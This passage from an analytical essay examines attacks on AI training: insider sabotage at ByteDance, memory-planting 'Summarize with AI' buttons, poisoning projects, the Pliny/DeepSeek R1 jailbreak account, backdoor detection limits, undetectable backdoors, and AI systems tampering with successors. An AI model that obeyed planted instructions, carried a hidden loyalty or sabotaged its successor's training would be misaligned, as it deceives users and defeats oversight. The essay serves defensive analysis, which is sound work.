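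The former colleagues describe much more extensive interference. They say it lasted about four months and affected both a research model that used no more than 100 chips and a more important video-generation model, Goku. The team spent much of that time rerunning jobs and checking hardware, data and settings, because the faults came and went. Tian joined some of the meetings about the problem. On 30 July 2024 a team member found altered code on one machine by chance, and the login records pointed to Tian. Three people have given this account under their own names, and 凤凰网 confirmed that two of them were joint first authors of the Goku paper. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to the new details when the article appeared.

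The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the target as ByteDance's infrastructure for training large language models. The former colleagues consider a video-generation project the most important. By either side's account, the interference sabotaged training, but nobody has alleged that it planted hidden behaviour in a model that ByteDance released to the public.

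ByteDance sued for 8m yuan ($1.1m) and a public apology. The court awarded it 500,000 yuan (about $69,000) for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim, and ByteDance has appealed. A ruling seen by Bloomberg also ordered Tian to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026), though he says the 500,000 yuan consisted of his wages and some of the company's legal costs. His career has recovered. A paper based on his work at ByteDance won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and his new company has raised nearly $30m at a valuation of $200m. The investors were paying for his research ability, but the case suggests that even public exposure may harm a talented researcher's career less than one would expect.

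Another Chinese case, by contrast, led to a prison sentence. On 3 September 2024 an engineer in Beijing, whom the reports call Wang, logged in to a computer cluster that his department had been told to stop using. He entered a command to delete another department's folder and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours and affected about 89 terabytes, including models and their training data, according to Sina's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026). Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and had to pay about 204,000 yuan ($28,000) in compensation. A court dismissed his appeal in June 2026. This was the city's first criminal case over damage to AI models, according to 每经网's *北京首例破坏AI模型刑案落槌* (2026).

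Deleting a model is an attack on availability, so Wang's case isn't tampering in the sense of changing how a model behaves. It does show how much L can vary for insiders. One man faces a bill of about $69,000 for interfering with training jobs, while another went to prison for nearly six years for deleting files. An insider who planted a subtle bias might do more harm than either man, and would have little idea what penalty to expect.

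### Engineers and executives

Few employees would tamper with training for money alone. Suppose an engineer earns $1m a year and would lose ten years' pay if caught. With a 20% chance of getting caught, a recruiter would have to offer at least $2m to cover the expected loss, and more to cover the risk of prison. The $500,000 assumed earlier for recruiting an insider is a quarter of that, and would be more realistic for a poorly paid contractor. Someone with a grievance or a strong belief might do it without being paid.

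The law also treats insiders differently depending on whom they work for. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. An employee acting alone would more likely face the computer-crime law whose application to authorised staff remains untested. A foreign state therefore has to persuade its recruit to accept a higher L than an employee acting out of private resentment would face.

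Executives could gain power by tampering with training. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about moments when a company's models suddenly become much more capable. A chief executive who secretly controlled such models could use them to sway public debate or government policy, and might be tempted to act before there were rules to prevent it. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence that executives can deceive outsiders for years.

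Volkswagen is the closest parallel. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, but the cars emitted far more on the road. A model with a backdoor would likewise behave well in tests and differently in use. In 2016 the company agreed to spend up to $14.7bn to settle the resulting claims in the United States. The risk of such a loss gives shareholders a strong reason to prevent executives from tampering, but the executives would bear only a small part of it.

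An executive or engineer may also do better to wait. Banerjee, in *Secretly Loyal AIs*, argues that a loyalty planted in Claude 4 Opus, a leading model in 2025, would have brought an attacker nothing of value. If a model can't pass the loyalty on to its successor, the attacker has to plant it again in every new generation and risk getting caught each time. With a 20% chance of getting caught per attempt, the chance of getting caught at least once in three attempts is 49%. On this argument, an insider who wants lasting power has good reason to wait until models can do most of the work of developing their successors.

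### Companies and criminals

Banerjee and Aarne's doubts about financial motives rest partly on their trading example, in which an attacker makes a model too optimistic about certain shares. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the attack costs $100,000, has a 10% chance of working, and would raise the share price by 1%. The attacker would need to hold $100m of the shares to break even on average. Repeating the trade ten times before anyone removed the change would reduce that to $10m, but it would give regulators ten sets of suspicious trades to examine, and criminals with $10m to invest have easier ways to make money.

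This argument is convincing for share prices and leading general-purpose models, but weaker for a model that controls payments directly. In the earlier fraud example, the bank's model itself approved the transfers, so the criminal group didn't have to guess how its tampering would affect thousands of traders. However, no public case of this kind seems to have involved poisoned training data.

Ordinary companies are already trying to influence what AI systems recommend. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 such attempts by 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields that included health, finance and law, and one sold security products. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites or in emails. Clicking one sent the assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it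 first in future. Ready-made tools for producing the buttons are freely available, and some are advertised as a way to get a brand into AI systems' memory.

These attempts targeted an assistant's memory, not its training. The memory is a list of facts and preferences stored about one user, who can delete the planted entry. Microsoft also didn't measure how many recommendations changed. It found that the technique's success varied between assistants, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked. The evidence is therefore about motive, showing that at least 31 companies thought a biased recommendation was worth having and weren't much worried about getting caught. The true number is probably higher, since the search covered only links sent by email.

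The choice of method makes sense financially. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, when a chatbot listed sponsored books first, readers chose one about seven percentage points more often than chance would predict. Suppose a company achieves the same effect and makes $50 on each extra sale. If 1,000 users have the false memory and each asks one relevant question a year, the company gains about $3,500, far more than it costs to add a button to a website. An attack on training that cost $100,000 and had a 10% chance of working would need to reach about 286,000 relevant questions to break even.

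A local accountancy firm will never come near that number, but a global brand might. For large companies, then, the obstacle is more the size of L than a lack of profit. Bribing a developer's employee to alter a model could bring criminal charges and cost the company far more than it gained, whereas a hidden button can pass for aggressive marketing. A company could also publish flattering articles in the hope that future models learn from them. This also targets training, but it costs little and is hard to distinguish from ordinary publicity.

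Banerjee and Aarne's conclusion therefore holds for criminals who want quick money from a leading model, but not for everyone with a commercial motive. Companies have tried to bias AI advice when doing so was cheap and carried almost no risk.

### Activists and terrorists

Some people simply want to damage AI models. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to computer code with logic errors and other bugs. They can hide these links in their pages so that AI companies' web crawlers collect the code. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's website as saying that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because they threaten humanity. An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies.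 If that is true, they have a good deal to lose from being identified by their employers, while website owners who take part probably risk much less.

This is a real attempt to influence training, but nobody has shown that it has affected a model. Landymore notes that it is unclear how many sites will join or how easily AI companies can filter out the data. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor doesn't help the project much, because that backdoor responded to a rare signal that the clean data didn't cover. Code with ordinary bugs has to compete with all the correct code in the training set. For it to make up even 0.1% of a trillion tokens of code, a million pages of 1,000 tokens each would have to survive filtering. Developers also test for a general loss of coding ability.

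By August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing data poisoning as a form of protest as well as a security concern, and warning of collateral damage. A damaged model would harm anyone who relied on it, including people who share the activists' worries. Artists who use poisoning have a narrower aim, which is to protect their own work. Their software subtly alters their pictures so that models trained on them learn the wrong things, but they would be just as satisfied if AI companies stopped copying their work.

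Terrorist organisations also have a political motive, but Banerjee and Aarne expect these groups' small budgets and limited skills to restrict them to crude poisoning of public data, which is easier to catch. Better AI tools could improve those skills. No attempt by such a group seems to be on record.

### "Pliny the Liberator" and DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on AI integrity are already happening, and they give one example. They write that in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put a backdoor in DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. Pliny is well known for "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and publishes collections of them online.

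The original account is much less conclusive. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that R1 dropped its restrictions when a user mentioned Pliny and asked it to behave like the models Pliny had "liberated". This worked without an internet connection, so the model couldn't have looked up the jailbreaks. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that it must have learned them from Pliny's repository during training. In July 2024, six months before the discovery, a participant in an online discussion had predicted that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models.

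Without a connection, R1 could not have searched the web at the time. Its training data probably included something about Pliny, but this could have come from the many posts and articles about Pliny's work. Figueroa and Pliny did not inspect the training data, and they had no comparison model trained without the repository. R1 was also easy to jailbreak by other means. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco reported that it had complied with all 50 harmful requests in their test. A request to imitate a famous jailbreaker might therefore have worked even if nobody had planted anything.

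They showed that a short request could unlock R1 offline. Poisoned training is a plausible explanation, and it would be a real backdoor if Pliny had put the text in the repository for that purpose. But the repository mainly served people who wanted to jailbreak models, and its text may have entered the training data by accident. There is no sign that any decision changed or that anyone gained financially. Pliny gained publicity and, as far as is known, suffered no penalty.

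In a similar demonstration a little later, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene song lyrics by having it search the web, where it found instructions that Pliny had posted months earlier, as The Stack reports. This was a run-time attack, though some observers called it poisoning as well.

### AI systems as attackers

The fourth kind of attacker in Banerjee and Aarne's ranking is an AI system that tampers with its successor's training. They thought existing models probably lacked the ability to do this, but expected that to change soon. The usual penalties would not deter such a system. For it, L would be retraining or replacement, which might happen anyway, so the threat of punishment would offer little protection.

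## Why so few attacks are on record

Researchers have been publishing attacks on training data for twenty years, but hardly anyone has documented one that changed an important decision. Attackers may have little to gain from tampering, or may be able to get the same results more easily in other ways. Defences and the fear of punishment may be stopping them. Some attacks may also have worked without anyone noticing.

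### Surveys and catalogues

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who work with machine learning, mostly in the United States and Europe, about attacks they had seen. Twenty-four (17.3%) had seen someone get around an AI system or workflow, but only five of those described an attack on machine learning itself. Ten described data breaches or ordinary computer crime, such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

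Two of the five respondents had seen poisoning. One wrote vaguely about retrained systems that gave false outputs. The other worked with a partner company whose staff labelled training data. The staff felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. This harmed the models, but the respondent didn't mention anyone using the models to steer a decision.

Two in 139 is 1.4%. If the sample were random, the true share could be between about 0.2% and 5%. But it wasn't random, because Grosse and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and online groups. Up to 35 of the respondents were academics without industry experience, and the survey took place before the release of ChatGPT.

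Some respondents couldn't tell an attack from an accident. One described a model that got worse after a single family of malware flooded its training data. This looked like poisoning, but a badly configured filter had caused it. Two others reported errors by self-driving cars and doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

Another source is ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It contained 33 case studies in October 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and 68 by the time of a later summary, EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* Many of these cases are exercises, in which researchers tested or demonstrated an attack. Of 40 of the 68 cases in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), 28 are exercises and 12 are real incidents, though the other 28 cases could change these proportions.

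| What happened in the 12 incidents | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People fed bad data to a system that would learn from it | 2 | Abuse aimed at Microsoft's chatbot Tay |
| People fooled a finished model through its inputs, or tried to | 3 | Disguises that passed an identity check |
| Attackers put hostile code into software that AI developers or users install | 3 | A fake component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library |
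| Outsiders got into badly protected computers or code | 2 | Theft of computing power from AI clusters |
| Attackers used an AI service to run their malware | 2 | Malware that asked a language model for commands |

Neither of the two poisoning incidents resembles a hidden change to an important model. In 2016, 4chan users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse by exploiting the way it learned from conversations. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. In 2020, somebody submitted many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a site where security companies share samples. MITRE doesn't report that any malware detector changed as a result. Five of 13 cases that MITRE added between December 2025 and March 2026 were incidents, and none of the five involved tampering with training.

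MITRE also rates the maturity of each technique. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been part of a real attack. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes MITRE's data, lists poisoning training data as "realized" but poisoning a model itself as only ["demonstrated"]. A single real case is enough for "realized", the top rating, so the rating doesn't measure how common a technique is.

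Lists of examples can make attacks seem more common than they are. The Israeli security think tank INSS (2026) illustrates the danger of corrupted data with four cases: Tay, the Pravda network, manipulation of Wikipedia and the LAION image collection, and altered data for a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Researchers carried out the last two as demonstrations, and nobody has measured how much the Pravda network has affected models through training. Of the four, only Tay is a confirmed attack that changed a model in use.

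### Whether attackers have enough to gain

Raff and colleagues, in work that first appeared in 2023, make the most detailed sceptical case. They rate poisoning as "unrealistic" for an attacker who knows little about how a system works, or only part of it, and "impractical" for one who knows everything. They argue that an attacker with that much access probably has easier options. For example, someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to fool its diagnostic model could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record.

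They also examined eight published attacks that others had called practical or real, most of them from ATLAS. For each one, they asked whether anyone would want to carry it out, whether an easier method existed, and whether ordinary safeguards would stop it. One attack used a printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition, but a guard would notice the patch. They found no example of poisoning by an attacker with limited knowledge, but their selection rules excluded both poisoning incidents in the table. They left out cases that relied only on human effort, such as Tay, and cases without a detailed outside reference, which would rule out VirusTotal.

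The recommended safeguard against poisoning is to digitally sign each training example together with its label. An attacker would then have to corrupt an example before it reached the labellers or get a job as a labeller, and could affect only new data. The owner could respond by going back to an earlier version.

Later research weakens two parts of this case. Raff and colleagues argue that an attacker who must change a lot of data would do better to put the effort elsewhere, but Souly and colleagues planted simple backdoors with 250 documents. Signatures work better for a company's own labelled images than for text from the open web, because neither they nor hashes help if a page was already malicious when the developer collected it. Developers also can't go back to clean data unless they know when the poisoning began.

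The practitioners in the survey were divided about poisoning. The most common reason for dismissing it, given in 14 replies, was that outsiders couldn't reach the data. One respondent, whose company trained its models on its own clinical studies, had good grounds for this view, but it is less convincing for a company that starts from a downloaded model. Eight respondents doubted that anyone would be motivated to try poisoning. Ten considered it relevant to their work, including one who used AI for security and called tampered training data one of the best ways for attackers to evade the system.

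Attackers have had little to gain so far, which helps explain why few attacks are on record but is a less reliable guide to future attacks. The catastrophic scenario in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* depends on AI that can do expert-level research, and even smaller gains, such as influence over military staff or coding agents, have grown quickly in the past two years. Poisoned text takes months to reach a released model, and discovering it can take months more, so many attacks that began in 2026 would not yet be public even if they had worked.

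### Cheaper attacks

In two of the incidents in ATLAS, people made millions of dollars by exploiting mistakes that models already made, without tampering with the models' training. Two people in China used manipulated camera images to get past the face-recognition check on a local government's tax system, sent invoices from a fake company, and collected $77m. In California, a man wore wigs to match forged driving licences, got past the identity-checking company ID.me, and filed at least 180 false unemployment claims, from which he received at least $3.4m.

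The table compares tampering with the main alternatives. The entries are rough judgements, based partly on the prices discussed earlier.

| Method | Cost | Time to a first result | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning public data | Possibly a few thousand dollars or less | Months, until the next model is released | Every user of the model, if it works |
| Tampering by a recruited insider | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | Weeks to months | Every user of the model |
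| Run-time attack | From under a cent for a false news item | Minutes to days | Systems that read the hostile input |
| Theft of data or weights | Ranges from very little to the cost of a major break-in | Days to months | Changes no decisions, but the thief can sell or use the goods |
| Fraud with forged documents | Low for each attempt | Days to weeks | One case at a time |

Fast attempts let an attacker learn from failure. Suppose each attempt at a run-time attack has a 1% chance of success. After 500 attempts, which might take an afternoon, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. The earlier example of poisoning public pages had a 1.2% chance of success. If the developer trains two new models a year and each gives the attacker one chance, the attacker has only an 11% chance of at least one success after five years.

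Attackers can also tamper with the software around a model without changing its weights. In July 2025, someone added destructive instructions for an AI agent to the code of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Four days later, Amazon sent them to users in an official release, but an error in the hostile code stopped it from running.

Tampering is most useful to someone who wants to influence many customers for a long time and can't control the model's inputs. Few criminals need that. An intelligence service might, but it has other options. The SolarWinds attack gave Russian intelligence officers a choice of 18,000 customers through an ordinary software update, and an enemy that wants Maven to overlook its missile launchers can try hiding or repainting them first.

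### What checks on data and models can find

Data filters try to remove poisoned documents before training. If a filter catches 99.9% of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through would have to place about 250,000, which takes more resources and is easier to notice. But Banerjee and Aarne calculate that those 250,000 documents would make up only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token training set.

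False alarms are a bigger obstacle. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents will flag 10 million in a collection of a billion. That is too many to check by hand, and discarding them all may make the model worse. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers test their filters by secretly planting known bad samples. This measures how well a filter catches familiar kinds of poison, but not new ones.

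Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, proved that poisoning labelled data must leave a statistical trace if it succeeds in planting a backdoor with a trigger. Altering examples so that a model learns the trigger makes the altered examples depend on the clean ones, and a statistical test can detect this dependence. In their experiments, the test's rate of missed poisoning was 1.2% higher than the best existing method's on a set of traffic signs and 0.5% lower on CIFAR, a standard set of small images. It raised slightly fewer false alarms on both.

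The proof shows only that a reasonably fast test can do better than guessing, which is less than the paper's title suggests. A test that was right 51% of the time would meet that standard. The proof also assumes that the data source was once clean, so that the defender has something to compare new data with. Developers who collect text from the whole web have no data they know to be clean.

Other tools look for backdoors in the finished model. Language models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so trigger-recovery tools get the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then test whether any fragment switches on unusual behaviour. Microsoft researchers reported in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that their scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

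That is a good result for simple backdoors, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. At that rate, scanning a million public models could produce up to 200,000 false alarms. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it, and it works less well when the planted behaviour has no fixed wording.

Signed checkpoints can reveal a swapped model, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that checking the weights is much harder during training, when they change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with. A full record of the weights and data at every step could take an impractical amount of storage. They consider all the main defences underdeveloped, including their own proposals.

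With existing tools, a defender therefore has a good chance of finding a crude backdoor in a model whose weights are available, but a much smaller chance of finding a subtle bias or a loyalty that depends on context. The tools are also too new to be the reason so few attacks came to light in earlier years.

### Advantages for defenders

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model develops harmful goals that nobody planted. One reason is that a developer can copy the attacker's method, plant loyalties in its own test models, and study them. An attacker also needs a way to check that a loyalty has taken hold, and defenders might find the same test. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, because nothing guarantees that such a test exists for every method.

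Another advantage is that there are few likely principals. Banerjee estimates that about 25 people deserve the most attention, including leaders of hostile states and heads of AI companies, and that adding technical insiders brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. Running 1,000 test conversations for each of 2,000 people would take 2 million conversations, which a large AI company can afford. But the tests also have to recreate the right situation, because Lamerton and Roger's models favoured their politician only with certain users.

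Banerjee expects attackers to leave the technical work to a company's own AI systems. They would then have to instruct those systems in ordinary language, and the company could search its chat logs for the instructions. A search wouldn't catch someone who prepared poisoned data elsewhere.

Models from different companies are also unlikely to have the same loyalties, since one attacker would have to get into all of those companies. This strengthens the case for using several vendors. Banerjee thinks this defence may not last, because one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the others, leaving no comparable models to check its own against.

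Finally, catching an attacker once can stop later attempts. A company can dismiss an employee who planted a loyalty in a model, and other companies can refuse to hire them. Misalignment has no culprit to remove and may return in the next training run. Catching an attacker helps less against states, which can recruit someone else.

These arguments are good reasons to expect that defence can work. They are weak evidence that it already has, because they describe what defenders could do, and Banerjee isn't confident that leading companies have the necessary monitoring and security.

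### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data or pretrained components. A 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Separate rules already require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents.

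American federal agencies have relied more on guidance, which companies can ignore. In May 2025 the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and several partners published *AI Data Security*, which recommends tracking where data comes from, signing it digitally and checking that nobody has altered it. Banerjee and Aarne propose further voluntary standards and a centre where AI companies and security agencies would share information about threats.

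These measures, like the newest detection tools, came too late to explain the lack of earlier cases. Reporting duties may at first increase the number of known attacks, because companies will have to disclose incidents they might once have kept quiet.

### How long tampering lasts and how often attackers are identified

The incidents in ATLAS also allow a rough estimate of d, the chance that an attacker is identified. One of the 12 was a security researcher finding an exposed system, so 11 were malicious. MITRE names or describes specific culprits in only three: the two tax fraudsters, the man in wigs and a Russian state hacking group. In six the attacker is unknown, and in the other two there is only a username or a crowd of anonymous users.

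That is 27% of the incidents that somebody noticed. If people notice only half of all attacks, d is about 14%. The figure is based on few cases, most of which didn't involve tampering with training. It may be lower for poisoning by outsiders, since nobody has publicly identified the individuals behind either of the two incidents in the table. It is probably higher for insiders. Investigators identified the culprit in both Chinese cases, although insiders who were never caught wouldn't appear in this comparison.

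Estimates of T, the time until the change is removed, vary even more. Attacks that cause visible damage end quickly, but quiet ones can last for months or years. Tay lasted less than a day. The fake PyTorch component was available for five days, and Amazon withdrew the hostile version of its assistant eight days after releasing it. Attackers exploited exposed AI clusters for at least seven months, the SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for about nine, and Juniper took three years to find the altered constant in its firewalls.

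The developer's release schedule also limits T. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that someone finds and removes a planted change, and the developer retires the model after a year. The change would then last about seven months on average, so T is about 0.6. Without the retirement date, the average would be ten months. These figures assume the change doesn't carry over to the next model.

Neither estimate suggests that deterrence alone keeps attackers away. An outsider with a 14% chance of being identified has much less to fear than an employee whose name is in the access logs.

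### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise mathematical sense. In their scenario, a dishonest company hired to train a model can give it a backdoor that the customer has practically no chance of finding, however many questions the customer asks the model.

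This works because the trigger behaves like a digital signature that only the company has the secret key to produce. The altered model gives a planted answer to any input with a valid signature. To find such an input by testing, the customer would in effect have to forge a signature, which no realistic amount of computing power can do if the signature scheme is secure.

A second result covers customers who can also inspect the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple models that rely heavily on random numbers chosen at the start of training. The company draws these numbers from a slightly altered distribution. Telling them apart from honestly drawn ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer.

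Both results assume that the attacker controls the training and that the customer has limited computing power. The second has not been proved for today's language models trained in the usual way. Neither result shows that an outsider could plant such a backdoor by publishing web pages. They are therefore most relevant to attacks by insiders and to customers who buy a model from a supplier they don't trust.

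The proof by Esfandiari and colleagues concerns traces in poisoned data, so it doesn't conflict with these results. The second kind of undetectable backdoor can exist even when the data is completely clean. To catch it, someone would have to check how the company trained the model, for example by repeating the training with random numbers the company didn't choose. Banerjee and Aarne recommend research into training runs that auditors can reproduce exactly, but note that current training usually isn't repeatable in this way.

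An undetectable backdoor can still have effects that people notice. If a bank's model approves fraudulent payments, the bank can notice the missing money even if no one can find the trigger. A backdoor that leaks information or occasionally adds a flaw to code could stay secret for much longer.

### What the missing cases imply

The lack of known attacks is informative only if people would have heard about them. Let A be the average number of successful attacks to expect over some period, and q the chance that any one of them becomes public. If the attacks are independent, the chance of hearing about none is:

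e^(−A·q)

If ten attacks are expected and each has a 0.1 chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none is e^(−1), or 0.37. If each has a 0.9 chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none falls to e^(−9), or about 0.0001. The lack of known cases is therefore strong evidence against there being many attacks that are easy to find, but it is unsurprising if most attacks stay hidden.

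Hearing of no attacks also does little to show whether attacks are rare or well hidden. If one attack is expected and it has a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing of none is 61%. If ten are expected and each has a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance is 37%. Someone who initially thought these two cases equally likely would, after hearing of no attacks, give the first a 62% chance and the second 38%.

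For an attack to become public, someone has to notice a problem, recognise it as an attack and report it publicly. If the chances of these steps are 50%, 50% and 40%, q is 0.1. Each step can fail. Respondents in the survey by Grosse and colleagues had trouble telling attacks from accidents, and the ByteDance team spent months checking hardware and settings before finding the altered code. Companies may also share incidents only in confidence. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a scheme in which trusted contributors exchange anonymised reports, so some known attacks may never reach the public catalogue.

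The value of q differs between attackers, and so does the best explanation for the lack of cases. Criminals who use a model to steal money leave losses that someone will investigate, so a large number of successful attacks would be hard to hide. They also have proven alternatives, such as the two identity frauds. For them, the evidence favours the explanation that other crimes are cheaper. It favours the same explanation for companies that want AI systems to recommend their products, since hiding an instruction in a button costs almost nothing.

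Activists and propagandists have openly tried to poison models or been exposed doing so, so plenty of people are willing to try. But there is no evidence that their material changed a released model in an important way. Filtering, removal of duplicates and later training probably weaken crude poisoning a great deal, which makes p small.

Deterrence is most plausible for a developer's own staff, who have careers to lose and whose access leaves records. But the two known Chinese culprits caused obvious disruption. An insider who made a small change and left the model working normally would be harder to find. The results of Goldwasser and colleagues apply best to someone with an insider's control.

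For states, the evidence is inconclusive. They can have a great deal to gain, sanctions may not deter them, and they would use a planted change sparingly, which makes q low. But they have other ways to spy, and nobody has shown that a complex loyalty can survive in a leading model. A low chance of success and good alternatives are enough to explain why no state is known to have done this, but a few successful operations kept secret would also explain it.

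Better measurements of q would help separate these possibilities. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises in which government teams test AI companies' security and in which private specialists try to poison leading models. The lack of known cases would be much more reassuring than it is now if defenders caught nine out of ten realistic attacks, but it would mean very little if they caught only one in ten.
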